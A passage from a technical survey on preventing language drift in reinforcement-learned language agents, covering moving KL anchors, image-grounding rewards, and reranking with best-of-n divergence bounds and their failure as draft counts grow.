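ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 method for long RLVR runs, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the anchor. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such runs stall after a few hundred steps with a fixed anchor because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective.

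In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. After the first run, for example, scores on programming problems dropped sharply with further training, and a reset restored progress. Overall, scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding.

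The design doesn't isolate the effect of the new anchor, because the optimizer restarted at the same time and several runs also changed the data, the reward or the length limit. The penalty was also very weak, with β = 0.0001. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound for a fixed anchor would allow a KL divergence of thousands of nats at this β. Liu and colleagues still found the penalty useful for keeping the model's output varied. They suggest that it helps most when the starting model already writes coherent reasoning, as theirs did.

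The anchor did not prevent every fault in the text. In the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. Adding a penalty for unfinished responses to the reward corrected this.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly. They trained models with GRPO, tuned β separately for fixed and reset anchors, and measured how often a judge preferred the model's response over a reference. A larger reward model judged summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged responses to general instructions.

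| Task and model | Fixed anchor | Reset anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a great deal on three of the four summarization models and hardly at all on instructions. A weaker penalty doesn't fully explain the gains on summaries. After 1,200 updates, a run with β = 0.3 and resets every 200 updates earned about the same training reward as a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed anchor, but the judge scored the reset run's summaries much higher. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original anchor helped less than resets did. Ackermann and colleagues argue that each stage lets the policy settle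 where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. On instructions, penalizing large gradients directly, without an anchor, worked better than either kind of anchor, with 59.2% for the largest model.

### Averaged weights in larger models

Averaging the weights of several versions of a network often produces a good network, at least when all the versions descend from the same starting point. In the film-review task, Noukhovitch and colleagues kept an average of the weights of a policy as it trained with PPO, and never fed that average back into training. The averaged policy offered a better trade-off between reward and drift than the PPO policy, but it gained reward more slowly than Elastic Reset.

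WARP (2024) uses such an average as the anchor in RLHF. Zhang and Ba adapted the idea to reasoning models and to a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine. Replacing GRPO's fixed anchor with a moving average raised the search model's mean accuracy on seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL divergence, which sums over the most probable next words instead of using only the sampled one, raised it to about 42%. With this estimate, η = 0.99 and updating the average every ten steps gave the best results, outperforming a fixed anchor.

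In the same test, WARP reached only 10.6%. Zhang and Ba attribute this to the form of its penalty, which counts the divergence of all later words against each word. They found this unhelpful in long responses, although Shah and colleagues got their best results on mathematics from a penalty of that form with a fixed anchor. Zhang and Ba report task scores but not how far the models moved from the original or whether their reasoning stayed readable, so the gains are not evidence that language drift was prevented.

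### When a moving anchor stops being a defense

A moving anchor eventually fails to prevent any departure from English that consistently earns slightly more reward. In the earlier example with odds of a thousand to one, "is cat?" needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β to overtake "is it a cat?" under a fixed anchor. If developers replace the anchor after each stage, the required advantage shrinks to 6.9β/k after k stages. With β = 1 and an advantage of only 0.1, "is cat?" becomes the more likely form after 70 stages.

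Even without any such advantage, a moving anchor can preserve an accidental change in the language. In the button game, a speaker that has switched to the reversed code is 1.76 nats from the human anchor, and the penalty keeps pulling it back if that anchor stays fixed. Once the anchor has also moved to the reversed code, the speaker incurs no penalty for using it, and returning to English would put the speaker 1.76 nats from the anchor. A reset therefore protects English only if the policy still uses it when the anchor is reset.

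A moving anchor is most useful when drift comes from noisy updates and training stops soon after the task score levels off. The 2022 translation experiment was designed to stop at that point, so its result is weak evidence about runs many times longer. A low penalty against a newer anchor shows only that the policy has not changed much recently, but in a long run developers can still measure the KL divergence from the original model.

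## Tying words to images

Images give an agent's words something to refer to that stays the same while the language changes. A grounding loss rewards a message for matching a picture of what it describes. Including pictures in the task does not by itself prevent drift. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes agents trained to find objects in images through dialogue, and identifies language drift as the major remaining problem. A partner that learns along with the speaker can come to connect any word with any object, so the score has to come from a frozen model trained on human captions.

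### Scoring a message against a picture

Developers first train an image-caption retrieval model on photographs with human captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The dot product of the two lists is the match score. Training raises each picture's match score with its own caption above its scores with other captions. The developers then freeze the model.

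When the speaker writes a message m, the frozen model compares it with the right picture i and with some distractors. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, define the reward as

R(m, i) = ln( e^match(m, i) / Σ e^match(m, i′) )

where the sum runs over all the candidate pictures, including the right one. This is the log-probability that the retrieval model picks the right picture.

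Suppose the right picture shows a child on a rock, one distractor shows a punk at a concert, and the other shows a dog. "A child on a rock" has match scores of 4, 1 and 1 with the three pictures, so the retrieval model picks the right one with probability 0.91, for a reward of −0.10. "A punk on a rock" has scores of 2, 4 and 1, which gives a probability of 0.11 and a reward of −2.17. A listener that has learned to read "punk" as "child" does equally well with either message, so only the image reward favors "child".

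Lee and colleagues added such a term to their French-to-English-to-German game. The speaker's full reward is

R = ln p_B(German | message) + β_LM · ln p_LM(message) + β_G · ln p_G(image | message)

The first term is the task reward from the listener, B, the second is a likelihood bonus from a language model, and the third is the grounding term. The speaker receives only the French caption, so the picture affects it only through the reward. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the language model's reward word by word, but this worked worse, possibly because it outweighed the single task reward for the whole message.

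### Results in the translation game

Lee and colleagues trained the retrieval model on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with English captions. For the likelihood bonus, they compared language models trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText103), MS COCO captions, Flickr30k captions, or all three. Each reward-trained result is an average over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
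|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Frozen speaker, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task + grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task + WikiText103 model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task + WikiText103 model + grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task + MS COCO model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task + MS COCO model + grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Task + Flickr30k model | 24.85 | 27.60 |
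| Task + Flickr30k model + grounding | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| Task + all three text sets | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Task + all three text sets + grounding | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The task reward alone improved the German by 8 points but reduced the speaker's English score by more than half. Every pair trained with constraints on English produced better German than the unconstrained pair, but none matched a model of the same size that translated French directly into German (30.73).

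Grounding raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points with all four language models. Scores varied by about as much between runs, so the agreement across the four models is better evidence than any single comparison. Lee and colleagues also report a significance test, but it compares sentences from one median run of each kind, so it leaves out the variation between runs.

The choice of training text mattered more than grounding. A language model trained on COCO captions, without grounding, preserved more English than the Wikipedia model with grounding. The model trained on all three sets had the most text but did worse than either caption model, presumably because Wikipedia dominated its training data. Part of the benefit of grounding may also come from captions rather than pictures, since the retrieval model learned from English captions like those the game uses for grading. Noukhovitch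 and colleagues later saw much less drift in this game, so the amount to repair also varies.

### "Punk" for "child"

Without constraints, the speaker repeated itself. To describe a man in a black jacket looking at a table, it wrote "a old teaching black watching on the" and then "table" six times. It left out the word "man", but the listener's German still mentioned a man. Across the development set, the unconstrained speaker used very common words too rarely, possibly because they do little to help the listener write the right sentence.

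The likelihood bonus had the opposite effect, because it favors common words. The speaker overused frequent tokens, including quotation marks, which are common in text collections but rare in captions. A Wikipedia language model assigned its messages slightly higher probability than those of the grounded speaker, but they were further from the correct English. Training with both terms kept word frequencies closest to those of the original speaker.

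Lee and colleagues also measured how often a message contained the exact word used in the human translation, this time on TED talks.

| Type of word | Task alone | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

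The language model restored the small grammatical words but had almost no effect on nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives rarer. In the example with the man at the table, the speaker trained with the language model produced "a old man in a jacket", and only the grounded speaker kept the detail that the jacket was black.

In one model, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 development examples whose English reference contains "child". One message read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly translated it as a child sitting on a rock. No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have formed the link during the game. The listener could learn it because it trained on correct German and could use any word that reliably accompanied "Kind" (child). Lee and colleagues saw fewer of these swaps with the language-model term, and none when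 they also used the image-grounding term.

### Why the two terms repair different faults

The language model does not receive the picture or the French sentence, so if "punk" is a reasonably common word, the bonus barely distinguishes "a punk sitting on a rock" from the correct caption. But it penalizes "sitting sitting on on" whatever the picture shows.

The grounding term has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss bad grammar. If bad grammar lowers a message's match with every candidate picture by the same amount c, each term in the fraction is multiplied by e^(−c), which cancels and leaves the reward unchanged. Grammar affects the reward only when it changes the match with some pictures more than others. Retrieval models may also be insensitive to word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tests this by checking whether a model scores an image's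 correct caption above four systematic reorderings of its words.

The two terms together approximate a better anchor. By Bayes' rule,

ln p(message) + ln p(image | message) = ln p(message | image) + ln p(image)

and the last term does not depend on the message. With equal weights, the language model and the retrieval model would therefore act like a likelihood bonus from a captioning model, which receives the picture. Lee and colleagues also rewarded the speaker for the entropy of its word choices. If all three weights were equal, the sum would be a KL penalty toward that captioning model, plus a constant. The equivalence is loose in practice, because they tuned the weights separately and the frozen models had learned from different text.

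### When the image score is the main reward

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, an image score dominated the training. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted captions with more detail than people usually give. They first trained a captioner on COCO with supervision, then trained it on a reward from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained on 400 million captioned images. The reward was 2.5 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the picture and the caption, with negative values set to zero.

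Training on the image score alone produced captions such as one ending "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues took human captions and randomly repeated, removed, inserted or reordered words in them. They then trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small added network, to tell the damaged captions from the originals. They added the network's estimate that a caption was grammatical, between 0 and 1, to the reward.

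The table compares captions by how often CLIP ranked the right picture first and by CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to rare phrases.

| Reward | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| Image score | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| Image score + CIDEr | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| Image score + grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |
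| Human captions | | 29.5% |

Captions from a model trained on the image score beat human captions at retrieval by a wide margin, but CLIP provided both the reward and the retrieval test. Adding the grammar term reduced that advantage somewhat and restored much of the overlap with human text. The remaining gap in CIDEr is not necessarily a fault, since the new captions mention details that the human ones omit. People preferred the new captions in 51% of comparisons and captions from a model trained on CIDEr in 31%.

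In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) measured the damage to grammar. After their captioner with the largest image encoder was trained on CLIP similarity alone, a classifier judged only 2.6% of its captions grammatical. Training on PAC-S, a similar score from a different image-text model, left 72.6% grammatical but still encouraged repetition, as in a caption that began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors".

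Their remedy, DiCO, builds a KL anchor into the loss. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the anchor multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, so the reward of a caption equals β · ln(π\*/ρ) plus a constant for each picture. DiCO uses this to replace the reward with a ratio of probabilities. For each picture, the captioner drafts five captions and the image scorer picks the best one, w. The loss is

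L = −ln σ( β · ln( π(w)/ρ(w) ) − β · Σ γᵢ · ln( π(lᵢ)/ρ(lᵢ) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, the lᵢ are the four other captions, and the weights γᵢ add up to one. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the anchor and the others lose it. Once the gap is wide, σ is close to one and the update fades, so a caption that already wins clearly has little further effect. The anchor ρ is the captioner from supervised training. It receives the picture, so it gives a low probability to a wrong noun as well as to a repeated word.

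When a model was trained with DiCO on CLIP similarity, 95.4% of its captions were grammatical, and its CIDEr score was 82.6, compared with 1.1 without the anchor. Its CLIP score was slightly lower than the unanchored model's (0.837 against 0.865), but its score on PAC-S, which wasn't used in training, was higher (0.856 against 0.834). Some of the unanchored model's extra CLIP score therefore came from features of that scorer rather than from a better match with the picture. The comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect, because DiCO also replaces reinforcement learning with a different training method.

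Rewarding text overlap can also limit drift. *L-CLIPScore* (2025) reports that language collapsed when training used only a lightweight version of the CLIP score, and that a 7:3 mix of that score with the text-overlap score CIDEr gave the best results on nearly all measures.

Dessì and colleagues used neither a text term nor an anchor, and their captions did not collapse. Their reward was the log-probability of finding the right picture among 100. For a captioner trained on COCO, retrieval accuracy rose from 74.2% to 84.8% while CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4. The very low learning rate, 10⁻⁷, probably kept the captioner near its starting point, and the contrastive reward may also have helped. A phrase such as "in background" fits nearly every picture, so it can raise a plain similarity score, but it doesn't raise the contrastive reward if it fits all the candidates equally well.

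Drifting from the training text can improve captions. A second captioner had learned from Conceptual Captions, a set of web page descriptions that are often vague once separated from the page. Training it on retrieval lowered its CIDEr from 87.2 to 55.3, a large drift by that measure. When Dessì and colleagues asked people to find the right picture among ten similar ones, people succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's captions, 42.8% with the human captions and 47.6% with the retrained captioner's. The retrained captioner used more words like "red" and "denim", while the human captions more often used words like "new" and "other".

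### Image labels and translation through pictures

Supervised training can also tie words to images, without a separate scorer. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained agents that began with no language. The sender saw two pictures and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. In half of the training steps, the sender instead labeled a picture with its conventional name, using the same internal representation of images.

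With the labeling task, success in the game stayed at 100% and the symbols became more meaningful. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used for them and measured the share of each group that belonged to its most common category, such as mammals or weapons. This share was 70% with labeling and 41% in a comparable setup without it. When the target had a name from the labeling task, the sender used that name in 47% of cases, compared with 1% expected by chance, but the game still allowed other codes.

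When people saw pairs of pictures from another image collection along with the sender's word, they picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Few of these pictures showed anything the sender had a word for. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants picked the right picture.

Later work applied such games to pretrained models. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*, proposed communication games as a further training step for language models that have learned only from text. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, tested the idea on mBART, a translation model pretrained on 25 languages. They wanted better translation without any pairs of translated sentences. In one version, the sender received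 a picture, described it in English or a second language, and the receiver picked the picture from a set. In the other version, the sender received an English caption instead of the picture. Both agents first trained on English captions, and the game's loss was

L = (loss for choosing the picture) + β · KL(sender, language model)

with the KL divergence averaged over the words of the message. The language model was a text-only version of mBART's decoder, and did not receive the picture.

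The baseline used only back-translation, in which a model translates its own text and learns to recover the original. The other models used the same amount of back-translation after the game. The table gives BLEU averaged over translation to and from English.

| Language | Back-translation only | Game with picture input | Game with caption input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.30 | 15.58 |
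| German | 22.39 | 21.93 | 22.42 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.14 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 |

The gains are small, and each figure is the best of three runs. Nepali had the largest relative gain, 15%, but that is only about half a BLEU point. With picture input, the Sinhala model lost almost all ability to translate. Downey and colleagues suspect that the sender learned to use image representations quite unlike the text representations needed for translation.

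The receiver in this game kept learning, so choosing the right picture did not tie the words to their meanings as Lee and colleagues' frozen retrieval model did. Only the English captions connected particular words to pictures. If the agents swapped two Nepali nouns, the picture task would not penalize the swap, and the text-only KL term would do so only where the swap made a sentence less probable.

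### Grounding rewards in vision-language models

Recent captioning work often replaces the similarity score with questions. In *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model writes a caption, and a frozen language model that cannot see the picture uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions. The captioner's reward is the share of correct answers. If a question is about the color of a frisbee, the caption has to mention that color. A filter keeps only questions that a vision-language model answers correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it, so general knowledge is not enough to answer them.

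A reader that knows ordinary English and does not adapt would also be misled if a captioner wrote "punk" for "child". Xing and colleagues based the reward on questions because captioners exploited learned judges of overall quality by writing too much or too little. Their 3-billion-parameter captioner performed about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model in a test of how informative captions are. They also kept a KL penalty, so the questions alone may not preserve fluency. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the reward to video.

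Other rewards measure separate properties of a caption. *CCCaption* (2026) scores how many of the image's facts the caption covers and how many of the caption's facts the image supports. *VCap* (2026) has a frozen model rate correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10, which makes language quality an explicit part of the reward again.

The same problem arises when a model reasons in words about a picture before answering. According to *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), a reward for drawing the right box around an object gives the same score to two lines of reasoning that name different objects. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for correct answers to spatial questions. The model was 65.2% accurate, but its reasoning contradicted its answer in 26.1% of cases, and over a quarter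 of its statements about the image were wrong.

Kancheti and colleagues added rewards for consistency and grounding, but found that consistency then improved at the expense of accuracy. They instead set a minimum level τ for each property and adjusted its weight λ after every batch:

new λ = λ + η · (τ − measured level)

where η is a small step size and λ stays between zero and a maximum. The weight grows while the model falls short of the minimum and shrinks once it exceeds it, much as an adaptive β follows a target divergence. The consistency and sentence-level grounding scores count only for correct answers, since a model could otherwise meet the minimums with accurate descriptions that lead to wrong answers. The method reduced contradictions from 24.5% to 1.7% and raised the grounding score by 13%, with better accuracy than ordinary GRPO. These are the same properties that AI judges rewarded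 during training, so the gains could partly reflect what the judges accept.

A simpler check uses an object detector. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages the detector's confidence that each thing named in the reasoning is in the picture. It multiplies that average by the overlap with the things named in a reference explanation, so naming one obvious object is not enough for a high score. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) rewards reasoning about videos for citing accurate visual details, and keeps a KL penalty. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) freezes the language model and trains only the parts that process images, because updating the language model would risk language drift.

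### What a picture cannot check

A message can identify a picture without describing it correctly. In Dessì and colleagues' experiment, people found the right picture from a caption that called a cartoon avatar a bird but also mentioned a pink nose. A retrieval reward would count this as a success. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several retrieval models during training, so that the captioner is less likely to overfit the quirks of one. This would help against errors peculiar to one model but not against false captions that work with all of them.

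Grounding also requires a picture for every training message and covers only what the picture shows. The translation game suits grounding unusually well because every sentence is an image caption. In a negotiation, a picture of two books and a hat could help keep "book" and "hat" in their ordinary senses, but it could not show that an agent has begun to say "I agree" before making a counteroffer.

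## Choosing among sentences from a frozen speaker

Reranking leaves the network that writes the sentences as supervised training made it, whereas penalties, mixed losses and grounding rewards all let the reward change it. The frozen speaker generates several sentences, a scorer rates how well each would serve the task, and the agent sends the highest-rated one. Lewis and colleagues did this in their negotiation game with rollouts, which used simulated conversations to score each sentence.

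### A model of the listener as the scorer

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a reranker for the referential game on Abstract Scenes, where a listener has to tell a target picture from a distractor. They trained a captioner and a listener model using only ordinary captions, which people had written for one picture at a time. The captioner receives only the target. The listener model takes a sentence and two pictures and estimates which picture the sentence describes.

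Suppose the target shows an owl in a hat sitting in a tree, and the distractor has no tree. The captioner may draft both "the owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the tree". Both are true, but only the sentence about the tree lets a person find the target reliably, so the listener model should prefer it. The full score of a message m is

score(m) = w · ln S(m | target) + (1 − w) · ln L(target | m, both pictures)

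where S is the captioner, L the listener model and w a weight between 0 and 1. The captioner's term is needed because the listener model is imperfect. A search that maximizes only L may find sentences that make the model pick the right picture but no longer resemble human language.

Andreas and Klein found that a very small weight on the captioner, w = 0.02, was enough to keep the messages fluent. People rated their fluency at 4.8 out of 5, the same as for the captioner alone. At this weight, a sentence that is 22,000 times less probable than its rival under the captioner still wins if the listener model's probability for the target is about 23% higher. Fluency dropped when w was zero, and larger weights made the messages generic. For one pair of pictures, the chosen sentence changed from "a hamburger on the ground" at w = 0 to "the airplane is in the sky" at w = 0.2.

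People who read the reranked messages picked the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the captioner alone and 69% for an earlier method that trained the captioner to contrast pictures. When the two pictures differed by one object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%. The two models never trained together or received a reward from the game, so they could not develop a private code.

### Rerankers compared with fine-tuned speakers

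Lazaridou and colleagues trained the scorer on the reward from the game. For each target, their frozen captioner drafted 20 sentences, and REINFORCE adjusted only the scorer that chose among them. They tried two forms, both of which can include the captioner's own probability ρ(s | target) for a sentence s:

product of experts: π(s) ∝ f(s | target, distractor) · ρ(s | target)^w

noisy channel: π(s) ∝ q(target | s, both pictures) · ρ(s | target)

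In the product of experts, f scores the 20 sentences against a combined representation of the two pictures, and can give a sentence a high score for any reason that earns reward. The weight w was 0 or 1. In the noisy channel, q compares the sentence with each picture separately and estimates the probability that a listener would pick the target. Here q has the same role as the listener model of Andreas and Klein, but it learns from the reward rather than captions.

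One of the other speakers in the comparison learned a code of 100 symbols from reward alone. Others started from the captioner and trained it further on the reward, with or without a KL penalty (β = 0.1), or trained on the reward and on captions at once. All the reward-trained speakers in the table learned together with a joint listener. The success columns give the share of difficult pairs on which the listener picked the target, with 400 human judgments per speaker. The last two columns give the log-probability of the messages, where lower values mean more drift. Log-probability under a text-only language model measures structural drift, and log-probability under a captioning model that receives the target measures semantic drift.

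| Speaker | Success with joint listener | Success with people | ln p(message) | ln p(message given picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 0.98 | 0.50 | | |
| Captioner, most probable words | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Fine-tuned on reward, no KL term | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL term | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 | −19.67 |
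| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 | −10.64 |
| Product of experts, w = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 | −8.79 |
| Product of experts, w = 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 | −8.59 |

Fine-tuning on the reward made the captioner less useful to people, and the KL penalty recovered less than half of that drop. Of the speakers in the table, only the noisy channel did significantly better with people than the captioner. It came close to a speaker that sent the human caption that overlapped least with the distractor's captions (0.87). Rerankers that chose among human captions did even better.

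The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the captioner, because the rerankers received both the target and the distractor, while the fine-tuned speaker received only the target. The speaker's network had learned to describe one picture, so adding a second was difficult. Without the distractor, the speaker could learn what kinds of detail usually help, but not which detail distinguishes a particular pair. A KL-penalized speaker given both pictures might have done better. But the missing distractor can't explain why fine-tuning made the speaker worse than the original captioner, which didn't receive the distractor either.

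Without the KL term, the fine-tuned speaker described one scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. The multi-task speaker with the lower caption weight wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent". The rerankers' drift scores stayed within about 1.6 nats of the captioner's. These scores favor rerankers by design, since one captioning model scores sentences that another wrote. But a comparison with human captions of the same picture gave a similar result. The overlap in three-word sequences was 0.30 for both the noisy channel and the captioner, 0.22 for fine-tuning with the KL term, and zero for fine-tuning without it.

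Freezing the captioner did not prevent semantic drift. The speaker that used "tree" for the ground was the product of experts with w = 0, which had a frozen captioner. Any captioner makes mistakes, and a scorer that trains with an adapting listener can learn to select the same mistake repeatedly. If 5% of drafts call the ground a tree, a set of 20 drafts has a 64% chance of containing at least one that does. Including the captioner's probability in the score (w = 1) makes the scorer less likely to select such a draft, and it improved both drift scores. Success with people was 0.78 instead of 0.81, but 400 judgments per speaker are too few to resolve a difference that small.

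Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener. Success with people rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for the product of experts with w = 0 and from 0.69 to 0.75 for fine-tuning with the KL term, which was still below the captioner's 0.78. It barely changed for the noisy channel (0.87) and fell slightly for multi-task training (0.68).

### A limit on divergence without a penalty

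Reranking has no β, but the number of drafts limits how far the agent can move from the frozen speaker ρ. The agent can send a sentence y only if y is among the n drafts, and the probability of that is at most n · ρ(y). For any scorer, therefore,

π(y) ≤ n · ρ(y)

KL(π, ρ) = E[ ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ] ≤ ln n

With 20 drafts, the agent's divergence from the frozen speaker is at most 3.00 nats. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same limit by comparing the agent with a rule that picks one of the same drafts at random. For a given set of n drafts, a definite choice diverges from a random one by ln n nats. Random choice reproduces the frozen speaker's distribution, and averaging over the drafts cannot increase the divergence, so the agent stays within ln n nats of the frozen speaker.

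The limit is tighter for plain best-of-n, where the agent always sends the draft with the highest score. Rank all the sentences that the speaker could write by their score, and let u be a sentence's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln( n · uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

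or 2.05 nats for n = 20. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the drafts rarely repeat. If the speaker has just two equally likely sentences, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. For questions with short, predictable answers, such as the capital of France, they found the formula loose even at about 20 drafts.

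These limits are strict compared with the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful continuations. By the best-of-n formula, a reranker would need about 60,000 drafts to reach 10 nats. The limit also applies to each sentence separately. Suppose "is cat?" makes up one in a thousand of the frozen speaker's questions, and the scorer always ranks it highest. With 20 drafts, the agent sends it only 2% of the time, and it would need 693 drafts to send it half the time. Under a KL penalty, a low enough β would let the agent send it almost every time.

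Reranking is a strong defense against sentences that people almost never use, but a weak one against familiar sentences with the wrong meaning. In the button game, people say "push blue" for the triangle one time in ten. If the scorer follows the reversed code, the agent sends "push blue" whenever it appears among the 20 drafts, which happens 88% of the time. The agent thus reverses the code at a divergence of only 1.66 nats.

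The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the drafts are sampled. To get more varied drafts, developers may raise the sampling temperature, which makes the word probabilities more even. The reranked agent then stays within ln n of this flattened distribution, which may produce more broken sentences than the speaker normally does.

Within its limit, best-of-n gets nearly as much reward as possible. Aouad and colleagues consider rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy is K nats from the anchor, its gain in average reward satisfies

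gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

for every positive t. The best choice of t makes the right side σ · √(2K), which would account for the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account left unexplained. For 20 drafts, this ceiling is 2.02σ, and the best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87σ above the mean.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, connect reranking directly to the KL penalty. In their variant, the number of drafts for each message is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the variant's KL divergence from the frozen speaker is at most 0.007 nats above that of π\*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, at the same average score. Developers can thus nearly match ideal KL-penalized training without training the speaker, but only for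 the score they chose.

### When more drafts make the choice worse

As n grows, the scorer is more likely to have overrated the winning draft. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that as n rises, the true quality of the winning draft changes direction at most once. If quality peaks and then falls, a developer who can measure it on some examples can set n at the peak.

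Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive roughly where the turn comes when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ. With few drafts, the higher mean matters most. With many, the wider spread wins, because it produces more extreme scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The two top scores cross at about

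n\* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / ( 2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)² ) )

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of scores is 0.4 larger for wrong answers, n\* is about 23. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 larger, n\* is about 270,000. So a developer can hardly guess a safe n from the scorer's average quality.

In tests with up to 32 drafts, harmful selection was uncommon. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In six of them, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average answer. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two drafts and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With another, each additional draft lowered accuracy, for a total loss of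 16.5 points. In these six cases, choosing a maximum number of drafts on half of the data raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 9 points.

Failures were rare with 32 drafts, but that is weak evidence that they would stay rare with more. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of drafts approaches 1/δ. A scorer that fails only on the top-scoring thousandth of drafts would therefore look safe with 32 drafts but could fail with 1,000.

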